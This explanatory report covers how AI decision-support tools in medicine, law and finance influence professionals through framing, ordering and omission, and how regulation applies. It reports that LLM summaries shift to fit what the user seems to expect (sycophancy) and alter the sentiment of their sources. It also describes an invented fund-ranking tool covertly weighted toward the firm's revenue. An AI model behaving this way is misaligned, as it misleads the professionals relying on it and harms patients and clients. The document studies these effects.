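# Regulation of AI decision support in clinical, legal and financial practice

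## How AI tools enter professional decisions and who regulates them

AI decision support is software that provides information, rankings, scores, summaries or recommendations to a person who formally makes the final decision. That decision is the recorded act for which a professional is accountable, such as a diagnosis, court filing, ruling, investment recommendation or loan refusal. Doctors use the software to summarise patients' records and flag suspicious regions on scans. Lawyers and judges use it to search case law and summarise filings, and lenders and financial advisers use it to score applicants and summarise investment research.

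Several bodies of rules apply to AI decision-support software in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, including medical-device law, professional codes, financial conduct rules and data protection law. Most of them predate the current tools and were written for other problems, such as faulty implants, careless lawyers or computers that refuse credit without human review. How well they fit depends in large part on the stage of a decision at which professionals use the software.

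### The steps of a decision

A professional decision takes several steps, even if it appears in the file as a single event. Somebody gathers facts, selects and summarises the ones that seem to matter, works out the options, ranks them or recommends one, decides, and records the decision. The steps do not always happen in this order (a doctor who leans towards one diagnosis may go back for another test), but the sequence is accurate enough to show where common kinds of tool are used.

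| Step | Medicine | Law and the courts | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Translation during a consultation | Search across case documents, transcription of recordings | Extraction of income and spending from an applicant's bank records |
| Selecting and summarising | Summaries of a patient's chart or of medical research | Summaries, chronologies, procedural histories | Summaries of investment research |
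| Generating options | Lists of possible diagnoses | Candidate precedents, questions for a hearing | Shortlists of funds or portfolios |
| Ranking or recommending | Probability that a scan shows a bleed | Search results in order of relevance, risk scores for defendants | Predicted chance that a borrower will default |
| Deciding | The doctor diagnoses or treats | The lawyer files, the judge rules | The adviser recommends, the lender approves or refuses |
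| Recording | Visit notes, discharge instructions | Draft orders and letters | Draft messages to clients |

Many tools fit more than one row. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of software that examines a CT scan of the head for an acute haemorrhage, highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a bleed. The highlighting is a kind of selection and the probability is close to a recommendation, but the radiologist sees both at once. A legal research tool also combines two functions, because it has to return cases in some order and therefore ranks them even when a lawyer only wanted to find them.

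### The basic terms

Earlier influence is the effect a tool has on a professional's view before the final decision, through the information it selects and how it orders, words or displays it. Suppose a chart summary leaves out a fainting episode from four years ago, and the doctor relying on the summary does not consider a heart problem or order an ECG. The file then shows a diagnosis that the doctor reached freely and reasonably from the facts in the summary, with no record that the episode was left out.

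Two psychological tendencies, automation bias and anchoring, make such influence more likely to persist. Automation bias is over-reliance on suggestions from an automated system. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something because the system did not flag it. A radiologist who skims the unhighlighted part of a scan risks the second error. Anchoring is the tendency to judge something closer to the first figure or answer seen. A loan officer who sees "12% chance of default" before opening an application will tend to settle nearer to 12% than one who reads the application first. A colleague's offhand guess can have the same effect, and anchoring can influence even someone who distrusts the number.

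Human oversight means the arrangements by which a person can understand, question, override or stop an AI system. Gaube and colleagues add that an organisation must deliberately assign somebody to oversight, and that this person must both monitor the system and be able to intervene. They judge oversight effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe. They also separate a task layer, where people do the work with the tool, from an oversight layer, where people watch over that work. In the CT example, the radiologist who reads the scan belongs to the task layer. The senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for declining accuracy belong to the oversight layer.

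The separation between user and overseer is less clear in a hospital than in theory. Gaube and colleagues count a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report as an example of real-time oversight. They also count the slower oversight of designers, who track errors over many cases, and compliance officers, who enforce legal duties. One doctor can therefore use the tool and oversee it at the same time, so the person meant to catch the tool's influence is also subject to it.

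This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use the term for active human involvement in the system's decisions as they happen. They contrast it with a human "on the loop", who lets the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human "in command", who keeps ultimate authority over it. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a body for specialists in health data and software, considers "human in the loop" widely endorsed but poorly defined. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* divide it into four loops. People shape the tool in the design loop, use it at the point of care in the clinical loop, approve it for use in the governance loop, and monitor and update it in the learning loop. The treating doctor usually works only in the clinical loop, where AMIA also places the question of how the output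 is presented. AMIA argues that a clinician's check of the output is not enough, because a clinician has so little information in any one encounter.

### How much professionals use these tools, and for what

The best recent figures for medicine come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share. Physicians also used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%) and to summarise patients' charts (28%). Only 17% used it to assist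 diagnosis.

Estimates of AI use vary more across surveys of lawyers. The State Bar of Texas (2026) found that 62% of the state's attorneys use AI, up from 30% in 2024. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law-firm attorneys reported using it at least once a week. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that 83% of more than 700 respondents use it at work. The surveys drew on different groups and did not all measure the same thing, so the gap between 62% and 83% means little. Reported uses are more consistent. Legal research was the most common use in Texas, at 53%, and was among the top four in Law360's survey, along with correspondence, document creation and summarising.

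Judges are more cautious, and the evidence on them is more detailed. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. When asked what they used AI for, 33 judges (30%) ticked legal research, five (4.5%) ticked "inform decisions" and two (1.8%) ticked "make decisions".

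The gap between 33 and five is odd, because legal research informs a ruling in any ordinary sense of the word. Most of the judges who let a tool look for precedents evidently did not think of it as informing their decisions. Similarly, fifteen judges said that they did not use AI in their work, though a few questions earlier they had named AI tools that they did use. Most of them were rare or monthly users, and Jaitley and colleagues allow that some may have answered by mistake. Still, the written comments describe uses that are easy to overlook. One judge turns to AI before starting research, as one would to a treatise. Another runs a web search and will "look at Gemini when it pops up", referring to Google's AI model. In some chambers, the clerks get a first summary of an unfamiliar legal issue from AI before opening the standard databases.

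The survey had a response rate of 22% and only six replies from appeals judges, so these numbers are rough, and a year later they are probably too low. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that by March 2026 federal judges were increasingly trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and hearing questions. Judges may also not know how their own staff use AI. About a quarter had no official policy on such use, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report it than to overstate it.

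In finance, UK regulators have asked most directly how far firms let software act alone. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, published a survey of 196 firms in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of them use AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% use AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for decision support, 46% let them act within set rules, and 2% give them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within a year.

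Of the 411 American investment advisory firms in the Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026), 80% had adopted AI tools. *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 70% of the surveyed firms restrict AI to internal work, such as drafting communications and summarising research, while 10% permit client-facing or other external uses. Clients may well not hear about the internal uses. *RIAs flag AI risk in Form ADV more often than they admit* (Green, 2026) describes a study of 388 of the brochures in which US advisers must describe their business to clients, and 23.7% of them disclosed any use of AI. The two studies covered different sets of firms, and the share depends on what one counts as disclosure, but 23.7% is far below 80%.

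In clinical, legal and financial practice, reported use of AI is mostly in the early steps of a decision and in drafting records, and tools that make the decision themselves are rare.

### Four kinds of rule, and whom each binds

Product regulation binds the maker. It applies when a company puts a tool on the market, before any patient or client is involved, and it depends heavily on what the company intends the tool to do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and demands more evidence for the higher ones, although US law excludes some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. Product rules can in principle cover a tool used at any step, including summarising, but regulators worry most about software that acts on its own or comes close to it. AMIA notes that decision support is generally considered lower risk when a clinician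 stands between the software and the patient. Product rules are less complete outside medicine. No US agency vets a legal research tool before a law firm buys it, and 63% of the Texas lawyers who use AI use ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.

Professional codes and licensing bind the individual practitioner. A medical board or bar authority can discipline a doctor or lawyer, and judges have their own conduct codes. These duties apply most clearly to the final decision and its record, such as a signed filing or a diagnosis in a chart. They also cover earlier work, as when a lawyer's duty of competence extends to research, but a disciplinary body usually hears of a case only after the finished work has gone wrong. Some errors are more likely to be discovered this way than others. One judge in the federal survey described a clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo on a question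 she had already researched. Ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist. Looking up the citations would expose that error, but it would not show that a memo citing only real cases had left out the best ones for the other side.

Conduct rules apply to firms, mainly in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines investment advisers, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) expects SEC examiners to assess whether firms have policies to supervise AI in areas from portfolio management to customer service. In Britain, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice. Because a firm has to supervise its whole process, conduct rules can cover the early steps more easily than a professional code can, though they mainly concern the advice or service the client receives. In the Investment Adviser Association's survey, only 48% of firms had a formal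 procedure for human oversight of AI outputs, and only 37% had one for testing and validating them.

Data protection and liability law bind the organisation that deploys the tool, such as a hospital, law firm or bank. Data protection duties begin as soon as the organisation collects personal data. In the EU and the UK, further duties apply if no human has a meaningful part in the decision. Liability law applies after a patient or investor has been harmed. A court considers whether the organisation, the professional or the tool's maker failed to take reasonable care. Uncertainty about who is liable concerns doctors. When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures that would make them trust AI more, they ranked clear liability frameworks first.

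One tool can fall under several regulators at once. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system answers to its conduct regulator for how it treats borrowers and to the data protection authority for how it uses their data, but the supplier has chosen what the loan officer's screen displays. In the UK survey, systems from outside suppliers made up 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on using them. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising a global survey of the sector, reports unresolved friction between financial firms and their vendors over who is accountable, although the established regulatory position is that the firms are.

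AI tools exert most of their influence before the final decision, while much of the law focuses on the person responsible for that decision. Does oversight of the final decision also address the influence a tool has already had through how it selected, ordered, worded and displayed information? If not fully, could rules on the tool's design address the rest?

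## Framing and presentation as forms of influence

A tool that states only true things can still change a professional's choice. The best-known evidence that wording alone can do this is *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), in which students imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that Programme A would save 200 people, while Programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose A. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under Programme C, while Programme D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although C and A are the same programme.

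Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. If v is the value a person puts on an outcome and w the weight they give to its probability, a gamble with outcomes x and y at probabilities p and q is worth w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y). Counting up from 600 deaths, saving 200 people feels worth more than a third of saving 600, so the sure option beats the gamble. Counting down from no deaths, losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble looks better.

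The students answered a short classroom questionnaire about hypothetical lives, so the percentages are a poor guide to behaviour on a hospital ward. Still, Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They define a "decision frame" as the chooser's own conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice. The frame depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the chooser's norms, habits and character, so two doctors reading the same screen may frame the patient's case differently.

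Framing in the narrow sense means describing the same facts in different ways that lead people to different choices. Presentation is broader and covers everything about how a tool shows information.

### Influence without a false statement

Most researchers who study AI-assisted decisions picture the AI giving a single recommendation, which a person accepts or rejects. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead treat the interface as a collection of cues, each of which can affect a person's reasoning. They built eight kinds of cue for the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and had 25 physicians think aloud while using them on difficult cases. Some cues led doctors to consider alternatives or resolve a contradiction, and others led them to prefer a particular plan. One cue showed only how often doctors had chosen a given plan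 for similar patients, so it contained no advice for the doctor to override.

Choosing what to include is probably the most powerful kind of presentation, because a reader cannot weigh what is missing. Doctors' summaries were selective long before software wrote any. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers compared one-line patient summaries by physicians and by AI without knowing which was which. One preferred a physician's version because the history it included "colors our approach to this person's abdominal pain". Another preferred the AI's version because the physician had left out a history of irregular heartbeat, which might explain the patient's dizziness and fall.

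A tool can also mislead by dividing one decision into several. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices between bets to make together, and 73% picked a combination that offered a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the combination that offered a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better either way. When another 86 people were shown the combined odds and amounts, all of them chose the better option. Software that shows an adviser each trade on a separate screen can lead the adviser to make the same mistake.

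The order in which people see information can also affect their judgment, at least among shoppers. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans an AI summary of a product's reviews either before or after some of the reviews, and asked them to rate the product on a five-point scale at every stage. The summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came first and about 0.4 when it came second, while the reviews had much the same effect in either position. Participants called the reviews more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how far the summary had moved them. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse their verdicts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reordering accurate facts.

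*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found a similar pattern. An AI summary at the top of the search results page shifted people's attitudes more than one in the middle. But its position made no significant difference to how useful people found it or how much they trusted it, so trust is a weak guide to how much a summary influences people.

Prescriptive wording gives an instruction ("start antibiotics"), while descriptive wording states a finding or risk and leaves the action open ("high risk of sepsis"). Descriptive wording can still frame the same facts in very different ways. *Testing feedback message framing and comparators to address prescribing of high-risk medications*, a trial protocol, describes two reports for nursing-home doctors, both based on the same prescribing data. One gives the proportion of residents at risk of harm from their drugs, with red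 emphasis on the graph, and the other gives the proportion safe from that harm.

AI summaries can change the tone of a text without anyone asking for it. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) on summarising news interviews and product reviews. In 21.86% of cases the summary had a different sentiment from its source. With product reviews, the most common change was from praise to a neutral tone. In 5.94% of cases the summary drew noticeably more on the beginning of the source than on the middle. The models were small or old even for 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different. The researchers also assumed an effect on readers without measuring it.

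Defaults work mainly through inertia. If an electronic order form opens with a drug, dose and quantity already filled in, the doctor can change them, but that takes effort. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, notes that people often leave default rules alone, partly because a default works as a suggestion.

The way a tool displays its confidence affects how settled a question looks. "Pneumonia", "probably pneumonia" and "pneumonia, 61%" can all come from the same calculation. *Digital health tools and point solutions* gives the example of a skin-cancer app that reaches an accurate answer in 40% of cases. Its vendor will prefer that figure to the equally true statement that 60% of results are indeterminate. A precise number may also hide how little data supports it, as when a lender's screen shows a 12% chance of default that the software calculated from a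 handful of similar borrowers.

An explanation gives the reader something to check, but it also directs their attention. If software marks a scan as suspicious and points to a shadow in the left lung, the radiologist has a reason to look there and may look less carefully at the right lung.

Timing can strengthen or weaken any of these effects. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* describes a widely accepted framework for clinical decision support, under which the right information should reach the right person in the right format, through the right channel and at the right time. A warning that appears as a doctor opens the chart can supply the doctor's first hypothesis. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that recommendations may fail to influence experts who have already formed a judgment.

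### Error, bias, persuasion, nudging and manipulation

Framing is easy to confuse with factual error. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one AI summary described a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe". Anyone who opens the record can find that error. If the summary had kept the word "moderate" but put the stenosis in the first line, above the sore knee that brought the patient in, that ordering would be framing, and a reader comparing the summary with the record would find nothing to correct.

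Biased prediction is a separate problem from framing. If a credit model overstates the risk of lending to self-employed people because its training data included few of them, the estimate is wrong for that group however the screen displays it. Better data would correct that bias, but it would not change how the screen frames an accurate estimate, such as by showing "12% chance of default" instead of "88% chance of repayment".

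*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses "persuasion" to mean offering reasons that the other person can think about and evaluate. "Consider surgery, because the fracture has moved since last week's scan" is persuasion, because the surgeon can check the scan. Printing "consider surgery" in red capitals adds emphasis but no reason. Reasons and emphasis are often mixed, because even a good reason has to be worded, and the wording can stress either the benefit of acting or the risk of waiting.

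Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. A nudge steers people towards an option without using significant material incentives, and leaves them free to choose another. Framing can be a nudge, but so can a reminder to check a patient's kidney function, which does not change how the options are described. A tool that blocks a prescription is not a nudge, and neither is a bonus for prescribing.

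Writers disagree about whether a nudge must be intentional. Susser and colleagues describe nudges as intentional changes to the setting of a choice, whereas Sunstein (2015), in *The Ethics of Nudging*, holds that even the weather nudges people. The difference matters for AI summaries because a summary may order the facts in a way that nobody intended.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Influence is hidden if its target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. By this test, a nutrition label is not manipulative because it openly informs. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is manipulative, though Susser and colleagues add that a greater benefit may justify it. In a law office, a list of cases labelled "adverse cases first" would not be manipulative.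 A supplier would be manipulating tired lawyers if it secretly tested which order of cases made them give up soonest and then used that order.

Other philosophers instead define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, or as pressure short of coercion. The disagreement is clearest in the debate over nudges, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. On Susser and colleagues' account, an ordering that no one designed cannot be manipulative, even if it misleads many doctors.

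### Can a presentation be neutral?

Sunstein's work suggests that nobody could fully comply with a rule requiring tools to present facts neutrally. Every shop shows some products first, every menu lists its dishes in some order, and every website's design affects what people choose. Sunstein concludes that it is pointless to object to nudging as such, though reasonable to object to particular nudges. The same reasoning applies to a patient's chart. Anyone summarizing it must leave something out, put the rest in some order, and choose words to describe each finding. Providing the full chart would still influence the reader, because sorting it by date also makes some facts easier to find than others.

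*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that influence begins before anyone sees a list of options, when a system's makers decide what counts as need, merit or risk. They might, for instance, use predicted cost as a measure of need. Ordering the list fairly would not undo that choice.

The argument is sound, but it does not make all presentations equally good. Sunstein himself thinks designers can aim for particular kinds of neutrality, such as neutrality among religions or political views. One can also compare two presentations without having a perfectly neutral one.

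One way to judge presentations is to compare the accuracy of the beliefs they produce. Researchers could ask doctors who have read only the summary and doctors who have read the whole chart how likely a blood clot is, and see which group comes closer to the truth. This would expose many bad omissions. It would not settle the disease problem, where both groups could work out that 200 people would live and 400 would die but still chose differently.

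How information is presented also affects how well it serves the user's goals. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and Sunstein gives the example of a GPS, which helps drivers reach a destination they have picked. The critics Whitman and Rizzo doubt that anyone can set standards for what makes people better off, a claim Sunstein calls extreme. A harder problem is that if people's preferences change with the frame, it is unclear which frame reveals their goal. Professionals also choose on behalf of somebody else. A summary might suit a doctor who wants to finish a shift on time but serve the patient badly, so the goals that count should be the patient's.

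Neutral wording may not lead to the most accurate decisions. Cabitza (2027), in *How Explanation Framing Shapes Reliance on AI in Clinical Decision Support*, reports that obstetric nurses diagnosed more accurately when the AI's explanations stressed gains or costs than when they were neutral, although stressing costs also often increased automation bias.

Asking whose interest a presentation serves is often easier, since payments leave records.

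### Practice Fusion

In January 2020 Practice Fusion, an electronic health record vendor, agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company had solicited nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to create a "pain" alert that prompted doctors to prescribe extended-release opioids. The drug company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, and Practice Fusion had promised that the extra prescriptions would bring a good return on the investment. Prosecutors said the system encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids to patients who might not need them (Ring, 2020, *US attorney announces $145M settlement in opioid case*). The settlement identified the payer only as "Pharma Co. X" (Covington, 2020, *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department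 of Justice Kickback Probe*).

Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors do not try a company as long as it meets set conditions. It agreed to pay just over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture. The civil allegations, which it did not admit, also covered thirteen other sponsored arrangements. Drug companies had allegedly helped to choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for when a doctor would see one, and in some cases drafted the text, though the doctor still signed every prescription. The civil settlements came to about $118.6 million, part of which concerned unrelated false statements about what the software could do.

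In the first criminal case against a health-record vendor, prosecutors charged Practice Fusion under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which makes it a crime to take payment for steering business that federal health programmes pay for. The statute applied because the company had taken payment for the alert. If an employee had written the same alert without outside payment, out of a sincere but mistaken view of pain treatment, there would have been no kickback to charge. The agreement also addressed design by requiring an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it. This condition did not cover unsponsored alerts or other vendors.

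### Why accuracy is not enough for a summary

A summary can mislead even when nobody has paid to influence it. In January 2024, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued in *JAMA* that AI summaries of patient records need to be more than accurate. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* reports that they found no comprehensive standards for such summaries, only a general view that they should be accurate and concise. Many different summaries of the same chart can meet both criteria. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) quotes them as saying that differences in length, organisation and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations and subsequent decisions", whether or not anyone intends it.

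In one demonstration, ChatGPT-4 summarised a few anonymised clinical documents. The same prompt on the same documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the history. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also changed depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or about pneumonia. This is an instance of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to fit its answer to what the user seems to expect. In another example, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added "fever". This is a plain error, but a dangerous one because fever completes a familiar picture of pneumonia.

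Goodman, Yi and Morgan proposed standards that include stress tests for sycophancy and for small errors with clinical consequences. They also proposed clinical trials of summarising tools before hospitals adopt them widely. They wanted the FDA to state that some requests, such as asking for the history relevant to a patient's risk of heart failure, make a summariser function as a medical device. They expected that many such tools could otherwise avoid device regulation.

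Their demonstration was small and used a model that is now long out of date. It showed that summaries vary, and they wanted clinical studies to measure the effect on treatment. Newer models should make fewer errors like the added fever, but any summary still has to put something first and leave something out. Omission may already be the larger problem. In the chart-review evaluation, ten physicians gave 147 sets of written comments on AI summaries inside a working record system. The comments were mostly favourable, but the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented facts.

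### Three test cases

The three cases below are invented. None of them contains a false statement, and in each a qualified professional makes the final decision.

A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The AI summary of her chart opens with her known heart failure and two admissions this year for the same symptom. Its last line mentions her knee operation three weeks ago, which raises the chance of a blood clot in the lung. The summary makes no recommendation, and its maker gains nothing from either diagnosis. The doctor could open the full chart, but six other patients are waiting, and the doctor treats her for heart failure without opening it.

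A small manufacturer is suing a supplier for $400,000 over faulty parts, and the supplier offers $150,000. The manufacturer's lawyer asks a research tool for a memo on the claim's prospects. The memo cites ten real cases and quotes them accurately. The six that claimants lost come first, under the heading "Litigation risk", and the four they won come at the end, including the only one from the court that would hear an appeal. The tool's vendor chose this order because customers had complained that adverse cases took them by surprise. The lawyer checks that all ten cases exist and advises the client to settle.

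A financial adviser asks an AI tool for funds to suit a 60-year-old client with $200,000 to invest. The tool lists five suitable funds, with correct fees and past returns. The adviser's firm earns 0.40% a year on money in the first fund and 0.15% on money in any of the others, which for this client is $800 a year against $300. The firm had the tool factor the firm's revenue into the ranking. The adviser does not know this and recommends the first fund.

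## What studies have measured about influence before the decision

The doctor, the lawyer and the adviser in the three invented cases may each have acted differently because of how a tool arranged true facts. Experiments can test whether real professionals are influenced in this way, and the most informative ones so far come from medicine.

### Telling people what to do, or flagging a risk

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared prescriptive with descriptive wording. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied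 whether the man was white or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group saw no AI output. The other four saw suggestions from GPT-2, an early language model that is now obsolete. The researchers had trained one version to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to treat men alike regardless of race or religion. Some participants read prescriptive advice, such as a recommendation to call for police help. Others read a descriptive flag that marked the call for risk of violence.

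Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police significantly more often for one group of men than another. With biased prescriptive advice, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned. If a clinician had a 50% chance of calling the police for a white man, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean about a 61% chance for an African-American man. The ratios for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical training gave little protection. With biased descriptive flags, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant disparity.

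The two wordings differed most clearly in how closely people followed the model. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82 (95% confidence interval 1.81 to 4.40). A biased flag multiplied them by 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33), which is no detectable effect. But the intervals for clinicians' racial and religious disparities overlap between the two wordings, so for clinicians it is safer to conclude that flags weakened the model's influence than that they removed the bias.

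The unbiased model also had less influence when it gave descriptive flags instead of prescriptive advice. Its advice multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while its flags multiplied them by 1.57 and had no significant effect on non-experts. A hospital that switched to descriptive wording would probably reduce some of the harm from a bad model but also lose some of the benefit of a good one.

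The two conditions also differed in more than wording, because when the model favoured medical help, the prescriptive version recommended it and the descriptive version showed no flag. Adam and colleagues add that the biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, which clinicians may have found unreasonable. They also concede that stating a man's race and religion outright may not have triggered prejudices that a name or an accent would have. The participants answered in 2021, when probably few of them had much practice with AI advice.

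### The trauma-care experiment

A later experiment seems to point the other way. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, recruited 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other trauma clinicians from six US hospital systems. Each worked through 12 cases of injured children, adapted from real ones. A voice read out the ambulance report and examination findings for about 90 seconds, and the participant had until 30 seconds after it stopped to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

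Three of the cases had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the vital signs and injuries as the voice mentioned them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk prediction and a recommendation on each treatment after the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Across 816 decisions, the odds of a correct answer were 1.80 times as high with the display and recommendations as with no support. With the display alone they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that was not statistically significant. The direct comparison between the two displays was not significant either (an odds ratio of 1.44, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.14), so the results do not establish that adding recommendations improved accuracy over the display alone.

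It is also unclear how the recommendations helped. Participants gave about half of their first answers before hearing the examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions that were due to come with a recommendation, they answered and moved on before it appeared. Correct recommendations led people to switch from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times, and incorrect recommendations led to a switch to the wrong answer only twice. Final answers given while the voice was still speaking were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in those with the display alone, although the screen was the same up to that point. Part of the gap may be chance, and part may arise because early mistakes that people corrected after seeing the recommendation are not counted among the early final answers.

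The two experiments put people in different positions, so their results do not simply contradict each other. The hotline participants judged fairly without AI and then received bad advice, so those who ignored it did better. Without AI, the trauma clinicians got just over half of these difficult decisions right, while the recommendations were right three times in four, so most clinicians stood to gain by following them. The hotline participants also saw the advice with the case, whereas many of the trauma clinicians had made up their minds before they saw the recommendation, so it worked more as a second opinion.

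"Descriptive" output also differed between the experiments. A flag for risk of violence is already a conclusion about the patient, whereas the trauma display collected findings and left the conclusion to the doctor. Doctors in the trauma experiment saw the prediction "high risk of severe bleeding" only alongside a recommendation on whether to give blood, so that experiment cannot show which of the two wordings is better.

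Twelve of the 35 participants ignored the AI's recommendations, and many worried about relying on the AI too much or about their legal position if they disagreed with it. Few had these worries about the summary of findings. One surgical resident thought it should be "pretty objective", but another resident noticed that it could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information". Mastrianni and colleagues suspect that doctors examine a summary less critically than a recommendation. If so, a badly arranged summary could do harm that a bad recommendation would not, because doctors would be less likely to question it.

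### What agreement rates hide

Many studies measure reliance on AI by counting how often the person's final answer matches the machine's. This is a poor measure of influence, since a doctor may have held the same view before seeing the machine's answer. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), define influence as the capacity of a system's output to change a user's mind, or at least the user's confidence in a decision. They distinguish it from persuasion, which they take to be intentional.

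To measure reliance on AI advice, researchers record the person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the person's final decision in each case. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. A doctor has relied on the AI too much if they switch from a right judgment to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice, and too little if they keep a wrong judgment after receiving right advice.

Several measures follow from counting the patterns. For automation bias, let *a* be the share of all decisions in which wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, and *b* the share in which the person kept a right answer against wrong advice. The measure is the ratio of their odds:

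[*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

A value well above 1 means that bad advice misled people more often than they resisted it. "Self-anchoring bias" applies the same formula to cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct, comparing how often people kept their wrong answer with how often they accepted the correction. The influence index is the AI's agreement with the final decisions minus its agreement with the first judgments, both adjusted for chance agreement.

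Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four medical studies with about 15,000 decisions, some 12,000 of them from the endoscopy study. They report 330 clinicians in total, although the four groups they describe add up to 314.

| Study | Clinicians and cases | Final agreement with AI | Answers changed after advice | Odds of a correct answer, with AI against without | Influence index | Self-anchoring bias |
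|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 clinicians, up to 90 videos | 81% | 8% | 1.21 | 0.13 | 1.90 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 21 clinicians, 20 tracings | 79% | 10% | 1.61 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 clinicians, 12 images | 72% | 24% | 2.00 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 clinicians, 120 scans | 71% | 6% | 1.06 | 0.00 | 6.94 |

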